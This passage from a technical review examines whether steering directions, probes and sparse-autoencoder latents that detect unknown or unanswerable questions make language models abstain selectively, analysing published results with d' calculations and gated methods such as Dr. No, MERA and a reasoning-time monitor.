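| Dense direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.95) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40) |

The brackets contain 95% intervals. Che and Li did not run rescue on the two latents. High scores are possible on these three tests, at least for a simple grammatical task. In Pythia-70M, a very small model, a set of 147 latents that track whether a subject is singular or plural scored 0.95, 0.95 and 0.88.

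The intervals for the published latents are wide, and none clearly excludes zero. The data are consistent with the unknown-entity latent accounting for a third of the gap under installation. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that neither latent carries most of the difference between known and unknown questions, but much weaker evidence that they carry almost none of it.

### Opposite results in Gemma and Llama

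The dense directions had much larger effects than the latents in both models. In Llama, installing the "unknown" values nearly reproduced the abstention rate on unknown questions, while removing them made little difference. In Gemma, removing them had a large effect and installing them had a smaller one.

Both patterns make sense if the direction is only one of several signals. Llama might abstain whenever any one of them indicates an unfamiliar name. Adding one signal would be enough to cause abstention, but removing it would change little because the others remain. Gemma might abstain only when several signals are present together, so that removing one prevents many abstentions while adding one often isn't enough. Che and Li make this general point about redundant and jointly necessary components, but they don't identify the other signals.

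The raw counts also allow a calculation that bears directly on the trade-off between correct abstention and over-abstention. Known questions already carry "known" values and unknown questions already carry "unknown" ones, so the installation and removal runs supply the missing rates for a model in which every question carries values of the same kind:

| Values along the dense direction | Gemma: known / unknown questions declined | Llama: known / unknown questions declined |
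|---|---|---|
| Each question keeps its own | 30% / 58% | 30% / 75% |
| All questions have "unknown" values | 38% / 58% | 70% / 75% |
| All questions have "known" values | 30% / 41% | 30% / 72% |

When the features are set to their "unknown" values everywhere, Llama declines known questions almost as often as unknown ones. This edit adds many over-abstentions but no correct abstentions, even though every value is within the natural range. Steering within that range is therefore not necessarily selective.

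When every question is given a "known" value, Gemma's gap shrinks from 28 points to 11, but Llama's shrinks only from 45 to 42. At this token, Gemma seems to rely on the direction for much of its ability to decline the right questions, while Llama seems to have other ways to do this. These figures don't directly predict the effect of ordinary steering, which doesn't give every question the same kind of value.

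### How far do the removal tests reach?

Earlier ablation studies found that later components of a network can compensate when researchers disable an earlier one, so a model may use a feature even if its removal score is low. Che and Li note that such compensation could make the removal score of 0.07 in Llama, and the weak rescue scores in both models, understate what the directions contribute.

Their edits also change only one token at one layer. They tested how much this matters with the refusal direction from their control experiment. Removing it at one token and layer lowered refusals by 6 points, while ablating it at every token and layer lowered them by 45. This may explain why removing the unknown-entity latent's value had so little effect, when Ferrando and colleagues saw a large drop in abstention after ablating its direction from all the weights. The two results are compatible,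 and the ablation result remains the best evidence that Gemma uses this direction somewhere. But it came from questions about unknown entities, so it can't distinguish a loss of knowledge-sensitivity from a general drop in abstention.

Setting one latent to a natural value also doesn't guarantee that the whole residual stream is in a natural state. To raise the unknown-entity latent's reading by 1, Che and Li had to add about 3.5 units of its vector, which may create a combination of activations that no real prompt would produce. With the grammatical features, two methods of setting the same values gave installation scores of 0.95 and 0.80 and rescue scores of 0.88 and 0.56, so the scores depend partly on the editing method.

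### A replication on a larger model

Testing one latent at a time doesn't show whether steering a larger group could make abstention more selective. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (Vicentino, 2026) tested both single latents and groups in Qwen3.6-27B, a model trained for step-by-step reasoning with more than ten times the parameters of Gemma 2 2B.

Detection also worked in the larger model. The best single latent, in layer 31, separated known from unknown entities with an AUC of 0.814 (95% interval 0.731 to 0.898). A direction made by subtracting group averages scored 0.859, and a simple classifier trained on the activations scored 0.887. Vicentino found no statistically reliable difference between the latent and these methods, and concluded that the latent's advantage is interpretability rather than better detection.

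Steering with the single latent did not improve the model's choice of which questions to refuse. Vicentino then ablated a group of 200 latents, about 0.3% of the autoencoder's dictionary. This had an effect 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than ablating random groups of the same size, which at first looked like evidence of a mechanism for calibrating refusals.

A second language model then judged whether the answers were correct. After the ablation, wrong answers to questions about known entities rose from 62% to 77%, correct answers fell from 8% to zero, and the remaining replies, which would include any abstentions, fell from 30% to 23%. The ablation had made the model confabulate more. The comparison with random groups could not show this because it measured only whether the chosen latents had an unusually large effect.

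The model initially answered only 8% of these questions correctly and got most of them wrong, which limits what the fall in correct answers can show. Even the "known" entities mostly came with questions it couldn't answer. The rise in wrong answers is more informative, because a useful edit would have replaced some wrong answers with abstentions.

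## Does a direction that detects unknown questions also make refusal selective?

The entity latents separated known from unknown names fairly well, but had little effect on which questions the model declined. In other experiments, steering with much more accurate detectors, some of which make almost no mistakes, still hasn't reliably made refusals more selective, so the latents' inaccuracy may not fully explain the result.

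Most of these detectors are linear probes. Researchers record a model's activations on labelled questions, then fit one weight for each entry of the activation vector so that the weighted sum is higher for unknown questions than for known ones. The weights form a vector, so researchers can also use them as a steering direction.

### Perfect detection in Gemma 2 2B

Galeone and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B on 50 questions about invented entities, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 onward, a linear probe separated the two sets with an AUC of 1.000, so every invented entity scored higher than every real one. A probe with 2,304 weights can separate almost any 100 points it was fitted to, so the researchers scored each question with a probe fitted to the other 99. Unusual spelling may still account for part of the separation.

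The model still made up answers to about 70% of questions about invented entities. The researchers tried to reduce this rate by steering the model along two detection directions.

The first direction was the difference between the average activations for the two sets. It also separated the sets perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less and fabricate more. The words it promoted had no common theme, and the researchers concluded that it had captured differences in prompt structure.

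The second direction comes from the model's output weights, which contain one vector for each word or word piece in its vocabulary. Adding a word's vector to the final activations makes that word more likely. The direction is the average of the vectors for cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", minus the average for words that often open a fabricated answer, such as "The" and "Paris". Steering along it reduced fabrication from about 70% to 40% on 100 questions about invented entities, and the model refused none of 50 questions about real entities.

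A sparse-autoencoder latent did worse. It was active on 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones, but amplifying it by a factor of up to 50 produced no additional refusals and reduced the number of correct answers by two.

Galeone and colleagues attribute the failure to a tendency to copy names. Near the top of the network, the model's leading prediction for the Norlandia question was "Nor", at about 99% probability. The part of the activation along the detection direction was about one-twelfth the size of the rest, and deleting it hardly changed the prediction. But the imbalance was even greater for real entities, so it alone can't explain why the model fabricates.

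### An angle of 83 degrees

Galeone and colleagues also built a refusal direction by subtracting the output weights for words such as "Yes" and "The" from those for words such as "No" and "cannot". Its cosine was 0.12 with the second detection direction, an angle of about 83°, and −0.06 with the class-mean direction. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, so they treat 0.12 as a weak but real alignment. The cosine with the second detection direction stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models from three families, and chat training barely changed it (0.1197 before, 0.1200 after).

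There is a simpler explanation for that consistency. The word lists overlap: both directions add "I" and subtract "The", while "It" appears on opposite sides. The detection direction uses five words on each side and the refusal direction four. If all the word vectors were equally long and perpendicular to each other, the overlap alone would give

$$\cos = \frac{(1 + 1 - 1)/(5 \cdot 4)}{\sqrt{2/5}\,\sqrt{2/4}} \approx 0.11$$

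The researchers used the same lists for every model, so this would also explain why the value was so stable. Real word vectors don't meet those conditions exactly, but 0.12 is weak evidence of a link between knowledge and refusal inside the model.

Galeone and colleagues found that the cosine did not predict whether steering along a detector would work. They compared hallucination with an easily steered behaviour, the model's habit of wrapping JSON (a data format) in code markers. One output-weight direction detected the wrapping and, when added, removed it from every reply. But a detector built from activations was nearly perpendicular to that direction, so the cosine was close to chance for JSON wrapping, which they could steer, as well as for hallucination, which they couldn't.

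The cosine also failed to predict how unsteered models behave. Llama 3.2 1B had a cosine of 0.20 and refused every question about an invented entity, while Gemma 2 2B fabricated most of its answers. Gemma 2 9B had nearly the same cosine as the 2B model but resisted the steering that had worked on the smaller model. A more useful test was whether the direction that controls a behaviour can also detect it. The controlling direction detected JSON formatting with an AUC of about 1, while the refusal direction detected hallucination with an AUC of about 0.7.

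### The 15-degree rotation

If one direction detects and another controls, a mixture might do both. Galeone and colleagues rotated the detection direction toward the refusal direction:

$$d_{\text{rot}}(\theta) = \cos\theta\; d_{\text{det}} + \sin\theta\; d_{\text{ref}\perp}$$

where $d_{\text{ref}\perp}$ is the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to the detection direction. They chose an angle of 15° and tested it on 115 new questions:

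| Questions | Unsteered | Steered | False refusals (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 obvious inventions | 40% refused | 73% refused | — |
| 30 plausible inventions | 13% refused | 60% refused | — |
| 25 easy real ones | 100% correct | 100% correct | 0 of 25 (0–13%) |
| 20 obscure real ones | 100% correct | 95% correct | 1 of 20 (1–24%) |
| 10 real ones with odd names | 60% correct | 60% correct | 0 of 10 (0–28%) |

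The only false refusal was on a question about Bosch's painting *The Garden of Earthly Delights*. The table is based on the assumption that this was the one obscure question on which the model lost a correct answer. The overall false-refusal rate is 1 in 55, or 1.8%, with a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 9.6%. On obscure questions, where over-abstention is most likely, the data are consistent with a rate above 20%.

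Gemma answered all 20 "obscure" questions correctly before steering. Only four of the 55 real questions were unknown to it, meaning it answered them wrong. All four had odd names, and the steered model apparently refused none of them. The test therefore measures how well steering separates invented things from real ones, and includes very few real questions that Gemma can't answer correctly.

The results clearly rule out random withholding, since refusals on invented entities rose from 16 to 40 of 60 while false refusals rose only from zero to one of 55. A threshold shift is harder to rule out. Adding half an abstention to each count gives a $d'$ of about 1.8 before steering and 2.4 after, and a pure threshold shift from 1.8 would have produced about five false refusals instead of one. But zero refusals in 55 questions is a very imprecise baseline. If the true starting rate was 0.1%, a threshold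 shift would produce about one false refusal, as observed.

It is also unclear whether the rotation helped. The larger test compares the rotated direction with no steering, so its gains could have come from the detection direction alone. The researchers chose the angle on 20 questions about invented entities, using the same steering strength at every angle. The model refused 60% of them without steering, 85% with the unrotated direction, 90% at 15° and 80% at 90°. The difference between 0° and 15° is a single question, and Galeone and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is too small to choose between angles.

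### A 97.4% probe and a 24.4% abstention rate

Llama 3.1 8B shows a similar gap between detection and abstention on SelfAware, a dataset of about 2,300 answerable questions and 1,000 unanswerable ones. The unanswerable questions include matters of opinion, hypotheticals and predictions. A linear probe at layer 15 separates the two groups with 97.4% balanced accuracy, but the model abstains on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

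The model abstains on 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and 27.4% of the answerable ones (641 of 2,337), so a high threshold for abstaining doesn't explain the low rate on unanswerable questions. Its $d'$ is about −0.1, compared with about 3.9 for a probe that is 97.4% accurate on both groups. Moving the threshold to raise the overall abstention rate would therefore withhold answers to about the same share of answerable and unanswerable questions.

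The unanswerable questions that the model answered even lay slightly further toward the "unanswerable" end of the class-mean direction than those it declined. The difference was about a third of a standard deviation, which is unlikely to occur by chance.

Llama may not know the answer to every "answerable" question, so some of the 641 abstentions may have been sensible. A small language model labelled the replies, and a human checked only 15 of its labels. The answerable questions came from existing quiz-style datasets and the unanswerable ones didn't, so the probe could partly be detecting the style of the questions rather than whether they can be answered.

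### Steering the first word of a refusal

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes with classifiers that did not use activations. On 784 factual questions, a probe predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly. A classifier that used the question's length, date, topic and assigned difficulty reached 80.0%. The probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that this model's activations add information beyond those four features.

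A second probe predicted whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer. It reached 89.4%, compared with 82.0% for the best text classifier, so it picked up information inside the model that the classifier missed. But all 147 refusals were on questions about events after the model's training cutoff. The model refused none of the 156 questions about earlier facts that it got wrong.

Kazei then refitted the probe using only questions about events after the cutoff, which gave a substantially different direction. Kazei steered along this direction at the last token of the prompt, with a strength of about 0.9 times the activation's length. Of the replies to questions the model had previously answered wrong, 97% began with a typical refusal word, usually "As" (as in "As of my knowledge cutoff"), but only 30% turned out to be refusals. When asked who directed *Emilia Pérez*, the unsteered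 model gave a wrong name, and the steered model began "As of 2024" and gave a different wrong name.

One of the 32,768 latents accounts for this effect particularly well. It promotes versions of "As" and is active on every refusal, but also on 49% of the wrong answers. Steering along its direction changed the first word to a refusal opener on all 30 test questions, but again produced refusals on only about 30%. Forcing the model to begin with "As", without editing any activations, produced refusals on 37%. With 30 questions per test, these rates are indistinguishable, so steering seems to have done little more than choose the first word.

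The cost to correct answers was large. At the same strength, the probe direction affected 30 previously wrong and 30 previously correct questions as follows:

| Before steering | Refused after | Wrong after | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 wrong | 9 | 18–21 | 0–3 |
| 30 correct | 4 | 9 | 17 |

The model lost 13 of its 30 correct answers under steering, which is a lot, although Kazei describes the correct answers as largely resisting it. If the two groups made up one test, selective accuracy would fall from 50% to 43% at best. Steering replaced nine wrong answers with refusals, but it also turned nine correct answers into wrong ones.

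Kazei pushed activations in the opposite direction rather than ablating the direction. With a push about 0.3 times the activation's length, 16 of 30 refusals became wrong answers and 12 remained refusals, while all 30 correct answers stayed correct. Pushes of the same length in random directions left at least 29 of the 30 refusals in place. Suppressing these refusals therefore mostly produced wrong answers, with little sign that the model had been withholding correct ones. Unlike ablation, this reverse push doesn't test whether the direction carries the information that separates one question from another.

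Gemma 2 2B was easier to steer. Within the same range of steering strengths, its refusal rate on questions it had previously answered wrong rose from zero to 30–40%, compared with 3–20% for random directions.

### Choosing a direction by its effect

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, worked in the opposite order. They gave Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B a passage and a question, with an instruction to reply "unanswerable" if the passage didn't contain the answer. They computed a class-mean difference at every layer and at several token positions, then added each candidate to the activations and scored its effect on the replies:

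$$\psi = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the reply to question $i$ begins with "un", the first token of "unanswerable", and $K$ is the number of validation questions. They kept the candidate with the highest score.

They then used that direction as a classifier, without steering, labeling a question unanswerable if the activation's projection onto the direction exceeded a threshold. Its average F1 across answerable and unanswerable questions was 83.7% for Llama and 82.4% for Gemma. A logistic-regression probe did somewhat better on the dataset it was trained on, but its recall fell by an average of 30.2% on other datasets, compared with 7.4% for the direction. With a recalibrated threshold, the direction also transferred to SelfAware, with F1 scores of 71–79%. On questions with false premises, it scored only 59–62%.

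Steering along the same direction did not make refusal selective. At the highest strength, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones, averaged over all datasets. This is less surprising given that Lavi and colleagues chose the direction using the score $\psi$, which averages over answerable and unanswerable questions, so a direction that makes the model reply "unanswerable" to everything gets an excellent score.

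Even the classifier's advantage over the model's own replies comes mostly from its threshold. The published recall and F1 scores, together with the equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, are enough to work out both abstention rates. For Llama they are:

| Dataset | Model's replies: unanswerable / answerable declined | $d'$ | Classifier: unanswerable / answerable flagged | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
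| SQuAD 2.0 | 57% / 4% | 2.0 | 80% / 15% | 1.9 |
| RepLiQA | 42% / under 1% | 2.4 | 96% / 3% | 3.6 |
| Natural Questions | 64% / 13% | 1.5 | 80% / 23% | 1.6 |
| MuSiQue | 89% / 48% | 1.3 | 78% / 24% | 1.5 |

On SQuAD, the classifier catches 23 points more of the unanswerable questions than the model declines, but it also flags more of the answerable ones, so its $d'$ is no higher. The direction separates the questions much better than the replies do only on RepLiQA, whose passages describe invented places and events that the model can't have memorised. For Gemma, the same calculation shows no clear advantage on any of the four datasets. A probe that catches more unanswerable questions than the model declines therefore doesn't by itself show that the model fails to use what it has detected, because the gap can come from a difference in thresholds, as on SQuAD, as well as from a real difference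 in sensitivity, as on SelfAware.

### Why probe accuracy can't stand in for a selectivity score

A simplified model makes the difference between detection and selectivity precise. Let $\delta$ be the average activation on unknown questions minus the average on known ones, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix describing how activations vary within each group. A probe has a weight vector $w$. Suppose that the later layers compute the margin for abstaining by taking the dot product of the activation with some fixed vector $r$. Steering adds $\alpha d$. Then

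$$\underbrace{\frac{w\cdot\delta}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma\, w}}}_{\text{probe's sensitivity}} \qquad \underbrace{\frac{r\cdot\delta}{\sqrt{r^{\top}\Sigma\, r}}}_{\text{refusals' sensitivity}} \qquad \underbrace{\alpha\, r\cdot d}_{\text{effect of steering}}$$

Fitting a probe finds the $w$ that maximizes the first quantity, but it doesn't affect $r$, which depends on the model's weights. Suppose that one coordinate of the activation is 2 for the LeBron James question and 6 for the Wilson Brown question, as before, but whether the model abstains depends only on how the later layers process a second coordinate, unrelated to knowledge. A probe on the first coordinate separates known from unknown questions perfectly, but steering along that coordinate has no effect on abstention. Steering along the second makes the model decline both known and unknown questions more often.

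The steering term is also the same for every question, so in this model, steering with any $d$ only shifts the threshold. Real layers aren't linear, so a direction could do better or worse than a threshold shift, but we couldn't tell which from its accuracy as a detector.

Kazei's experiments compared two probes for the same behaviour, one fitted to the activations before the model's final rescaling step and the other to those after it. Their accuracies were 88.9% and 89.4%, but steering at the same strength changed the opening word to a refusal on 41% of held-out questions with the first direction and 92% with the second. The probes' accuracy didn't predict how strongly the directions would affect behaviour, let alone which questions the model would decline.

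An accurate probe shows that a classifier can use information at that layer to tell which labelled group each question belongs to. Researchers still have to count refusals on known and unknown questions to find out whether steering makes refusal selective.

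## How often do steered models refuse questions they can answer, and can gating prevent it?

Most steering papers measure little beyond the behaviour they target. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) reviewed twelve steering methods and benchmarks. Eight of the papers checked that the steered model still wrote fluently or did well on standard tests, but only two checked behaviours closely related to the target, one of them only partially. For abstention, the most important related behaviour is answering known questions. Some recent work measures this, and several groups have tried to protect it by steering only when a detector flags the question.

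### Over-abstention in Qwen3-4B

Itai and colleagues measured abstention on both questions in each matched pair. They used 128 test pairs for each of three causes of abstention: ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm. They steered Qwen3-4B at every layer, at strengths from 2 to 32, and sampled three replies to each question.

At strength 16, adding the missing-knowledge direction in some middle layers made the model abstain more often on fictional entities, but it also raised over-abstention on real ones. This over-abstention appeared at moderate strengths, whether or not the model reasoned step by step before answering. The paper plots the rates for each layer and strength but doesn't give the numbers, so readers can't calculate a reliable $d'$ before and after steering. The rise in both rates could reflect a shift in the threshold for abstaining, a gain in sensitivity or a loss of sensitivity.

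Qwen refused all the harmful requests both before and after steering, so steering couldn't add any correct refusals. It did make Qwen refuse more of the harmless requests, so every added refusal was a mistake.

Itai and colleagues compared steering strengths at the layer where steering changed the abstention rates most. This is a sensible way to show that the direction controls abstention, but a developer would want the layer with the fewest lost answers for a given number of correct abstentions, which may be a different layer.

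Steering for one cause of abstention also had uneven effects on the others. The ambiguity direction changed abstention on questions about fictional entities but not on harmful requests. The missing-knowledge and harm directions each affected both of the other categories. In one example, the unsteered model's output expressed doubt that a film had a character called Susie Trenton. After the researchers subtracted the harm direction, the model named a made-up actress as having played her.

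The directions overlap only modestly. At the layers where each had the most effect, the cosine similarity was 0.19 between missing knowledge and harm, 0.16 between missing knowledge and ambiguity, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm. Son and colleagues reported much higher values, but they used different models and prompts, and took their values from the layer with the greatest overlap.

Random vectors of the same length caused no systematic change in either rate, although Itai and colleagues ran this control only once.

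### Does *Dr. No* move the curve or move along it?

Hasanov and colleagues claim that *Dr. No* improves the trade-off itself, so that a model abstains on more unanswerable questions for the same loss of correct answers. In their main experiments, LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B answers multiple-choice questions about images and can choose an explicit option to abstain.

*Dr. No* builds a training set of 5,000 answerable and 20,000 unanswerable questions. It makes the unanswerable ones by swapping the image, asking about absent objects, adding false premises or removing the correct option. It keeps only the questions that the unsteered model handles correctly, then looks for sparse-autoencoder latents that are more active when the model abstains and others that are more active when it answers. At every token of the prompt, it adds the directions of the top three abstention latents and subtracts those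 of the top three answering latents. A gate, described below, scales the steering strength for each question.

On UNK-VQA, a set of visual questions, steering raised abstention on unanswerable questions from 33.2% to 50.3% and lowered accuracy on answerable ones from 37.5% to 31.5%. Hasanov and colleagues don't report how often the model abstained on answerable questions, so the usual $d'$ can't be calculated, but a similar value for the *extra* abstentions can be calculated from their accuracy figures. In *Dr. No*, steering removed 6.0 of the 37.5 points of correct answers (16%) and made the model decline 17.1 of the 66.8 points of unanswerable questions it had answered before (26%). Treating these percentages as $F$ and $H$ gives a $d'$ of 0.34, where zero would mean that steering withheld answers at random.

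| Method (LLaVA, UNK-VQA) | Correct answers lost | Unanswerable questions newly declined | $d'$ of the extra abstentions | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dr. No* | 16% | 26% | 0.34 | 38.7% |
| Prompt that tells the model to abstain when unsure | 84% | 91% | 0.34 | 11.5% |
| Withholding by the model's estimate that its answer is true | 19% | 23% | 0.14 | 37.3% |
| Withholding by average log-probability | 17% | 17% | 0.01 | 36.7% |

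The second and third columns are net changes, so they would be wrong if a method also turned many wrong answers into right ones.

The prompt and *Dr. No* have the same $d'$, although the prompt's harmonic mean is 11.5% and *Dr. No*'s is 38.7%. If the two bell curves are equally wide, both methods separate the questions equally well, but the prompt makes the model abstain at a far lower threshold. The prompt's lower harmonic mean is then due to this threshold, which a developer could perhaps raise with milder wording.

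The uncertainty baselines are also very weak on this test. Withholding 16% of the unsteered model's answers at random would give a harmonic mean of about 36.7%, and the six uncertainty methods that Hasanov and colleagues tested scored between 36.4% and 37.3%. Beating them therefore shows little more than beating random withholding. *Dr. No* does beat random withholding, as the 95% interval for its score is 38.0% to 39.5%.

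Another baseline adds a constant to the score of the "Unanswerable" option, which only shifts the threshold for abstaining. The main comparison uses a constant of 1, which gave a harmonic mean of 36.3%. A constant of 2 gave 38.0%, with 29.4% accuracy on answerable questions and 53.8% abstention on unanswerable ones. *Dr. No* at a strength of 7 gave nearly the same result, with 29.5% accuracy and 54.4% abstention. At its chosen strength of 5 it did better than the constant, so it may improve the trade-off somewhat on UNK-VQA, but this advantage disappears when the steering gets stronger.

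Hasanov and colleagues base their claim about the curve on MM-UPD, which pairs each solvable visual question with an unsolvable version. Its main score, dual accuracy, counts a pair only if the model answers the first and abstains on the second:

| Why the question is unsolvable | Unsteered | *Dr. No* | Best uncertainty baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct option is missing | 24.6% | 30.2% | 41.3% |
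| The options don't fit the question | 37.2% | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| The question doesn't fit the image | 53.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |

*Dr. No* improves on the unsteered model in every row but beats the best baseline only in the last. It averages 44.4%, against 48.1% for withholding answers based on log-probability. These scores weaken the claim of an outward shift but don't settle it, because the methods abstain at very different rates. When the correct option is missing, *Dr. No* abstains on 40.9% of the unsolvable questions and keeps 80.4% accuracy on the solvable ones, while the log-probability method abstains on 78.7% and keeps 61.6% accuracy. The $d'$ of the extra abstentions is about 1.2 for both, which suggests that the two methods are on roughly the same curve. When the options don't fit the question, *Dr. No* does better, with a $d'$ of 1.9 against 1.5. These estimates for *Dr. No* are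 imprecise because they depend on net accuracy losses of less than one percentage point.

The strongest results come from maths problems in text. Averaged over three sets from *AbstentionBench*, *Dr. No* raised Qwen3.5-2B's abstention on unanswerable problems from 71.0% to 88.2%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell only from 71.3% to 69.2%. Withholding answers based on log-probability gave similar accuracy (69.0%) but only 84.4% abstention. The paper states that *Dr. No* has the best harmonic mean on all three sets, but its table shows semantic entropy scoring higher on one of them (78.4% against 77.1%). On MuSiQue, where the model has to combine facts from several passages, *Dr. No* scored slightly below the unsteered model.

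Hasanov and colleagues suggest that the chosen latents mostly detect mismatches, such as a question about something that isn't in the image. This would explain why steering helps least when the image and question match and only the correct option is missing.

### Steering only when a detector fires

A fixed vector pushes every question toward abstention. A gate multiplies it by a number that depends on the question:

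$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\, g(q)\, d$$

With a hard gate, $g(q)$ is 1 if a detector flags the question and 0 otherwise, so an unflagged question gets the unsteered model's answer. A gate can therefore keep the model answering known questions even if the vector would make it refuse all of them.

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) compares a prompt's activations with a condition vector and adds a refusal vector only if the match passes a threshold. This is meant to prevent the indiscriminate refusals that ordinary steering causes. The paper reports that results depend heavily on the threshold and other settings, and that a poor refusal vector can fail to produce refusals even when the condition is correctly detected. The method controls which instructions a model refuses, so the paper doesn't show how many answerable factual questions a knowledge-based gate would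 stop a model from refusing.

*Dr. No* has a soft gate, which scales the push instead of switching it on and off. It takes the average activation $u$ of the selected abstention latents at the last token of the prompt and computes

$$g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u-\tau)/T}}$$

The threshold $\tau$ is halfway between the training-set averages of $u$ for abstentions and answers, and $T$ is a quarter of the distance between them. A question at the abstention average therefore gets 88% of the full push, and one at the answer average still gets 12%. Hasanov and colleagues tested random latents, only the abstention latents, and only the answering latents, but they don't report a comparison with the gate turned off, so the gate's contribution to the results above is unknown.

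Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, let the strength vary too. Their method, MERA, uses a probe that estimates the probability $\hat p(h)$ that the model is about to make an error. It then looks for the smallest push that brings this estimate down to a chosen limit $\ell$:

$$\min_v \|v\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat p(h+v) \le \ell$$

If the probe is a logistic classifier with weights $w$ and offset $b$, the solution is

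$$v = -\frac{\max\{0,\; w\cdot h + b - \mathrm{logit}(\ell)\}}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

where $\mathrm{logit}(\ell) = \ln\frac{\ell}{1-\ell}$. If the estimate is already below the limit, the push is zero. Above it, the push grows with the probe's score, and every steered question ends up with an estimate of exactly $\ell$.

In MERA (Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention), "abstention" means that the method leaves the model unsteered when it can't make a confident correction, not that the model declines to answer. MERA tries to correct wrong answers, so any harm to known questions would be lost accuracy rather than over-abstention. Hedström and colleagues report that it corrects errors without degrading performance.

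Other researchers are more reserved about MERA. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) describes it as designed mainly for supervised tasks rather than open-ended text. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) compared it with its own adaptive method for reducing toxic text. In most settings, models steered with MERA retained less general knowledge for the same reduction in toxicity, though the two methods did about equally well with Gemma 2 2B. These comparisons did not involve declining unknown questions. A developer could adapt MERA to push harder toward abstention as the estimated chance of an error rises, but the result would still depend on the probe's estimates.

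### A monitor for reasoning models

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues gated a different kind of intervention. They gave maths problems that lacked necessary information or had other flaws to models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. The models often noticed the flaw while reasoning, but either invented the missing details or kept going until they reached the length limit.

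The monitor reads the model's activations while the model reasons, but doesn't add a steering vector. At the end of each segment, for example at the word "wait", a linear probe estimates the probability that the problem is unanswerable, averaged over the reasoning so far. If the average passes a threshold, the system inserts an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the reasoning depends on missing information, then ends the reasoning.

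The researchers tested five models on 284 unanswerable and 284 answerable problems:

| Model | Abstention on unanswerable problems | Accuracy on answerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% |

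Each model lost at most seven correct answers, or 2.5 percentage points. On a second set of maths problems, accuracy fell by less than two points for every model. This is good evidence that a gated intervention can greatly increase abstention with little loss of accuracy, at least on maths problems with visible flaws.

The table can't show how often the models abstained on answerable problems, because accuracy doesn't change when a model abstains on a problem it would otherwise have gotten wrong. Before the intervention, the models got between 30% and 39% of answerable problems wrong. Accuracy still measures most of what a user would lose, since these abstentions only replace errors.

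Liu and colleagues also compared their probe with triggers based on what the model wrote. For one trigger, the system interrupted the model's reasoning, asked for an answer, and inserted the instruction if the reply was "I don't know". With R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, this trigger produced 41.6% abstention and 66.8% accuracy, while the probe produced 73.9% abstention and 67.3% accuracy. The intervention was the same each time, so the probe's better result must come from the gate.

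The instruction also increased abstention. When the monitor ended the reasoning early without it, R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on 26.1% of the unanswerable problems, compared with 60.9% with the instruction. It also invented an answer to 33.4% of them, more than it did without any intervention.

### A gated system is limited by its gate

Suppose a hard gate flags a share $H_g$ of unknown questions and $F_g$ of known ones. Steering then makes the model refuse a share $s_U$ of the flagged unknown questions and $s_K$ of the flagged known ones. If the unsteered model never abstains, the final rates are

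$$H = H_g\, s_U, \qquad F = F_g\, s_K$$

If steering always produces a refusal, $s_U$ and $s_K$ are both 1, and the system declines every question the gate flags, plus any others the unsteered model already declines. A developer could get the same decisions by keeping the probe, removing the steering vector and replacing each flagged answer with "I don't know". Steering might produce a more natural or informative refusal, but it can't make the system more selective than the probe alone.

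When steering doesn't always work, the result depends on where it fails. Suppose the gate flags 80% of unknown questions and 10% of known ones:

| Share of flagged questions refused | $H$ | $F$ | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |
| Half of the unknown and half of the known | 40% | 5% | 1.4 |
| 90% of the unknown and half of the known | 72% | 5% | 2.2 |

If the push fails equally often on known and unknown questions, the system does worse than its gate alone. To beat the gate, the push has to work more often on unknown questions than on known ones. Even then, the gain can be small. In the last row, the probe alone with a stricter threshold could also reach an $H$ of 72%, with an $F$ of about 6% instead of 5%.

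Liu and colleagues' monitor may benefit from a second filter like this, because its instruction still lets the model answer. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the share of "I don't know" replies at the point of intervention rose from 30.1% to 78.1%, so roughly a fifth of the questions still got some other reply. Most of the probes classified about 80% of problems correctly by the end of the reasoning. If such a probe flags about 20% of answerable problems, the small losses of accuracy suggest that the models often answered those problems anyway, or would have got them wrong. Testing this would require a baseline that withholds every flagged answer, which is missing.

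Hasanov and colleagues come close to testing this baseline. They measured how well their latents, used as a detector without steering, separated answerable from unanswerable questions. The latents did best on the MM-UPD questions with mismatched options or images and worst on those missing the correct option, a pattern similar to that for steering. But the paper doesn't report the accuracy and abstention rates that would result from withholding answers with that detector, so its results don't show whether steering improves on the detector alone.

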